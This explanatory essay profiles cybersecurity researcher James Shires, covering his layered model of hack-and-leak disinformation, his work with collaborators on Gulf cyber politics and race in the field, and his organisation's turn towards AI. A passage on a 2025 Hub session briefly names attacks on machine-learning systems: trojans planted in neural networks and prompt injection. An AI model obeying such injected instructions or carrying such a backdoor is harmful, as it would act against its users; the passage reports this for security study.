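Shires starts with a simple model of a leak, in which an outsider gains access to something said or done in private and spreads it. A hack-and-leak operation is also private, because the hackers want to keep their part in it secret. Investigators can gain access to that secret and spread it, which produces a leak about a leak. He calls this the second order, and the process can continue. Each new layer gives someone another chance to falsify or exaggerate.

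His example is a set of intelligence documents that John Ratcliffe, President Trump's director of national intelligence, declassified shortly before the 2020 election. Shires counts five layers:

1. Hackers stole and leaked the DNC's documents.
2. Hillary Clinton's campaign allegedly planned to tie Trump to Russia and the hack.
3. Russian intelligence analysts described this alleged plan.
4. American intelligence agencies wrote about the Russian analysis.
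5. Ratcliffe declassified the American documents.

The American agencies said they didn't know whether the allegation was accurate, or how far the Russian analysis might reflect exaggeration or fabrication. Trump's supporters nevertheless took the documents as proof that the Russia story was a hoax, while his opponents replied that Ratcliffe was spreading Russian disinformation. Each side could fit the release into what it already believed, because they had taken different views of the earlier layers.

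Shires therefore expects little from fact-checking alone. A fact-checker would have to work back through every layer, which takes a lot of time and can introduce new biases. People can also imitate fact-checkers, as the Conservative Party did when it renamed its Twitter account "Factcheck UK" during the 2019 British election campaign. He is equally wary of governments that answer disinformation with leaks or falsehoods of their own, because an opponent can expose the operation and use it as material for the next one.

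The model is good at untangling a complicated sequence, but it is misleading to call every layer "disinformation". The DNC emails were stolen, but Shires himself notes that hack-and-leak operations need not contain anything false. Some of the higher layers may also be accurate. The layers are disputed claims, and an analyst still has to decide which are true. One of the paper's reviewers warned that even its account of the Ratcliffe documents could look like "an attack on right-wing politics".

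An online experiment supports one of his starting points, that people tend to regard leaks as unusually frank. *Hacking the discourse*, a working paper published by a Stanford research centre, found that participants generally rated leaked emails as more credible than other political information from anonymous sources. Forgers can exploit that trust, as they did with the fake Saudi cable in 2015. Shires thinks the trust may fade, because audiences who have seen many leaks, including many doctored ones, may stop finding them especially credible.

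## With whom has he worked, and how did he come to work on AI?

Shires has worked most closely with Max Smeets, his co-director at Virtual Routes. He has also written with Joyce Hakmeh on the Gulf states, with Bassant Hassib on Egypt, and with Densua Mumford on race among cybersecurity experts. He began working on AI later, mainly through Virtual Routes, which now runs research, courses and events on the subject.

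### Max Smeets and the European network

Shires, Smeets and the American law professor Robert Chesney co-edited *Cyberspace and Instability*, which Edinburgh University Press published in 2023. By then, Shires and Smeets had been running ECCRI together for about three years.

Phillips's *Reflecting on the European Cyber Conflict Research Initiative Forum at Oxford University* describes ECCRI as a collective of professionals, scholars, journalists and government officials. Researchers who study cyber conflict need contacts in companies and governments, which hold most of the evidence about attacks. In 2024 ECCRI held its first Cyber Forum, at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, starting with a workshop by the security company Mandiant. Phillips lists the main subjects as policy, China, how well cyberattacks work, and prepositioning (getting into an opponent's networks early to have access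 in a later crisis), and does not include AI.

The organisation, now called Virtual Routes, holds meetings, publishes an online magazine, *Binding Hook*, tracks countermeasures against ransomware, and offers free cybersecurity support through a services centre. It has run a European Cybersecurity Fellowship every year since 2022, and the fifth cohort is for 2026–27. Its Google.org-funded training programme now reaches more than 20 universities. Virtual Routes ran four online sessions on cybersecurity careers for their students between June and October 2026, which it describes in *Securing the digital future* (2026).

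### Joyce Hakmeh and Bassant Hassib

Shires wrote for Chatham House before he worked there. While he was at Leiden, he and Joyce Hakmeh, then a senior research fellow at Chatham House, wrote about the cyber resilience of the Gulf states, meaning their ability to keep essential systems running during an attack and recover afterwards. Hakmeh also co-edited the *Journal of Cyber Policy* and co-chaired a cybercrime working group at the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. According to Chatham House, she was developing projects in cyber capacity-building, including simulation exercises for senior decision-makers. Capacity-building helps countries acquire the skills and institutions they need for cybersecurity. In later work with Mumford, Shires criticised some of the assumptions behind capacity-building.

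In a 2021 article, he and Bassant Hassib presented the Egyptian part of his thesis to policy readers through the Atlantic Council. Its opening, which ME Policy reproduces, describes cybersecurity as a key area of political contest in turbulent times. It gives Egypt since January 2011, when the uprising against Hosni Mubarak began, as the starkest example.

### Densua Mumford and the question of who counts as an expert

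Shires had studied how people perform expertise at cybersecurity conferences in the Gulf, and he and Mumford later examined whose performance other people believe. Mumford mainly researches the international relations of African states, and she works with decolonial theory, the view that colonial ways of ranking peoples and their knowledge have outlasted colonial rule.

They published their answer, *Toward a decolonial cybersecurity*, in the academic journal *Security Studies* in September 2023. Two months later they summarised it for a wider audience in an essay for E-IR, *Race and Coloniality in Cybersecurity*. They argue that race affects whom people accept as a legitimate holder of European and American technical knowledge, and therefore whose advice people follow.

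Mumford and Shires used interviews and observation in the Gulf to identify three stereotyped roles: the White European or American expert, the Gulf client or "native" manager, and the South Asian contractor. They stress that the expert community itself constructed these categories and that many people, such as British Asian experts, don't fit them neatly. The experts they studied had similar standards of knowledge, went to the same conferences and held similar advanced degrees from American and British institutions. Yet Gulf businesses and officials favoured those they saw as White and gave less attention to South Asians and other non-Arab people of colour. Differences in skill can't explain this preference if the experts' training really was equal.

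Mumford and Shires describe two hierarchies. The "hierarchy of rationality" ranks people by how capable of sound judgement they seem. White experts are at the top, and the interviews show that people saw the Gulf as backward, short of skills and a consumer of other people's cybersecurity knowledge. The "hierarchy of authority" ranks people by how seriously decision-makers take their warnings. South Asian interviewees said that others dismissed their knowledge, and that they risked frustrating their Gulf superiors by complaining or speaking up about threats. A Gulf manager seen as a naïve client can therefore rank low in the first hierarchy and still have the power to ignore a South Asian contractor in the second.

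Besides treating people unfairly, this could make networks less safe. A contractor who notices an intrusion but expects a reprimand for reporting it may say nothing. Mumford and Shires claim that race shapes cybersecurity outcomes, but the essay's evidence is about how experts were treated and includes no breach that followed an ignored warning.

They trace both hierarchies to the Gulf's "semicolonial" history. The Gulf territories were never formal colonies, but Britain kept intelligence outposts and satellite installations there throughout the twentieth century, and some remain. British and American companies won key military and technology contracts, and the Gulf states continued to depend on both countries for equipment and expertise. This history gave rise to the stereotype of the rich Arab client who buys advanced technology but can't use it in a sophisticated way.

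The position of South Asian contractors has another source, the *kafala* system, under which migrant workers depend on a local sponsor. Mumford and Shires argue that this system, which also began in the colonial era, keeps Asians and Africans at the bottom of a racial hierarchy. They acknowledge that cybersecurity contractors earn far more than manual or domestic workers, but the contractors have low pay and little job security for their industry.

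Some of the pattern might have simpler causes. A contractor who could easily lose a job has good reason to keep quiet, whatever their race, and a client may trust a consultant because they work for a famous American firm. Mumford and Shires could fairly reply that insecure contracts and the prestige of Western firms are products of colonial history. But then it is hard to tell how much race adds to the effects of employment and nationality.

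British Asian experts would make a good test. A White consultant and a British Asian consultant from the same London firm have the same passport, employer and type of contract, so these couldn't explain it if Gulf clients consistently listened more to the White consultant. The essay mentions British Asian experts only as people who don't fit the categories.

The essay also argues that cybersecurity has largely avoided the debates about race seen around other technologies. This is broadly fair, but Whyte (2022) had already raised the subject in *Cybersecurity, Race, and the Politics of Truth*, which uses the Black Lives Matter movement as a case study to examine the racial politics behind the field's growing interest in disinformation and foreign influence. The essay doesn't cite Whyte. Its fieldwork among the experts is more original, and covers a region that Whyte's American case did not.

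Mumford and Shires want three changes in the study and practice of cybersecurity. One is for researchers to examine the field's colonial assumptions, starting with the idea of "maturity", which international programmes use to compare how well developed cybersecurity is in different countries. Mumford and Shires point out that colonial powers also judged other cultures by their technology, and warn that maturity ratings can cast Europe and America as teachers and everyone else as pupils. That is a real risk, though a government can still learn something useful from a rating, such as that it has no team for responding to attacks. The criticism is strongest where a rating's designers treat the European or American way of organising cybersecurity as the only way to mature.

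They also want more research on what they call the "transnational techno-elite", a network across Silicon Valley, foreign ministries, intelligence agencies, international organisations, consultancies and Western universities. Its members tend to be young, male and English-speaking, and they believe in a technological race in which other cultures must catch up. Shires has spent his career close to this network, in Western universities and in work with Google and the OSCE. He therefore has good access to the people he is criticising, but is also part of the structure he describes.

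Finally, Mumford and Shires argue that cybersecurity should draw on the knowledge of many communities, especially marginalised ones, and recruit its experts from them. They think a field that deals only with threats to states and other powerful institutions will deepen insecurity for most of the world's people. They explain why this matters better than they explain how it would work. An organisation with a limited security budget would still have to choose between communities that face different threats, and Mumford and Shires don't say how it should choose.

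### From a 2017 talk to a programme on AI

Shires's first recorded connection with AI came while he was a doctoral student. According to OxTalks, he hosted a lunchtime talk at Oxford on 26 October 2017 by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale. The talk, "The Global Politics of the AI Revolution: A Research Agenda", was part of a series on international relations. Shires therefore knew of AI as a subject for his discipline five years before ChatGPT made it popular. But hosting a talk takes little commitment. He was still doing his conference fieldwork in the Middle East, and his main publications over the next few years were about cybersecurity.

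Shires and Mumford discuss AI at the start of their 2023 essay. They write that many people warn that it could reproduce "multiple forms of domination", including racism and misogyny. They credit Timnit Gebru, a former ethics lead at Google, and her team with ample evidence that AI's training data is racialised and gendered, and that its effects on society are racialised. They add that the military, capitalist and Eurocentric origins of technologies influence what people imagine technology is for. They use AI mainly as a contrast, because critics had forced a debate about race in AI and they wanted one in cybersecurity.

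AI had a more permanent place at Virtual Routes by October 2025, when its AI-Cybersecurity Research and Policy Hub, a membership network, was already holding events. Applicants use the sign-up form to describe their research area and what they would like to contribute, and to say whether an existing member recommends them.

The Hub covers problems such as attacks on machine-learning systems. Sven Herpig of the think tank interface spoke about these at a Hub session on 23 October 2025, according to interface's *Four Horsemen of the AI-pocalypse* (2025). Some attacks are physical, such as altering the lane markings on a road to mislead a vehicle that steers by camera. Others target the model, either by planting a hidden "trojan" in a neural network or by prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads.

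Herpig explained why some of these threats might not yet be critical. He was more concerned about companies designing software around machine learning, the limits of traditional IT security, and "vibe coding", in which people have AI write their programs and may repeatedly reproduce its security flaws. Shires co-directs the organisation that hosted the session but may not share Herpig's views.

The teaching at Virtual Routes has also moved towards AI. Its website lists a summer bootcamp on defence against ransomware among past courses, while the current bootcamp covers cybersecurity and AI. The change was probably gradual, since the past courses include one on the foundations of both subjects. Virtual Routes also offers a toolkit on the use of AI in cybersecurity.

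In autumn 2026, Virtual Routes devoted a series of its research colloquium to AI. *The role of AI in global politics and security* (Virtual Routes, 2026) lists topics including open-source software communities, autonomous cyber operations, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and China's efforts to develop such models. Autonomous operations are closest to Shires's earlier research on cyber conflict. The sessions on companies and China go well beyond that research, covering who controls AI and whether governments can regulate it. In early November, Virtual Routes also helped organise a discussion of AI smart glasses, with the University of the West of England among its partners.

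The Hewlett Foundation's grant for the Emerging Technology and Security Observatory comes to about $417,000 a year, which could pay for a small research team but not a large institute. The grant may be part of a much bigger programme, since the observatory matches that programme's subject and timing. At the Aspen Security Forum on 16 July 2026, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced that it aimed to give $100 million by 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It had already announced $10 million in exploratory grants that February. If the observatory's grant does come from this programme, funders' interests probably help to explain why Virtual Routes now works on emerging technology as well as cyber conflict.

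Shires has also taken part in this work himself through the OSCE. The officials he and Smeets met in Switzerland were their countries' points of contact under one of the OSCE's confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps to reduce the risk that misunderstandings lead to conflict. His Vienna briefing is the clearest sign that he, as well as the organisation he runs, now works on AI.
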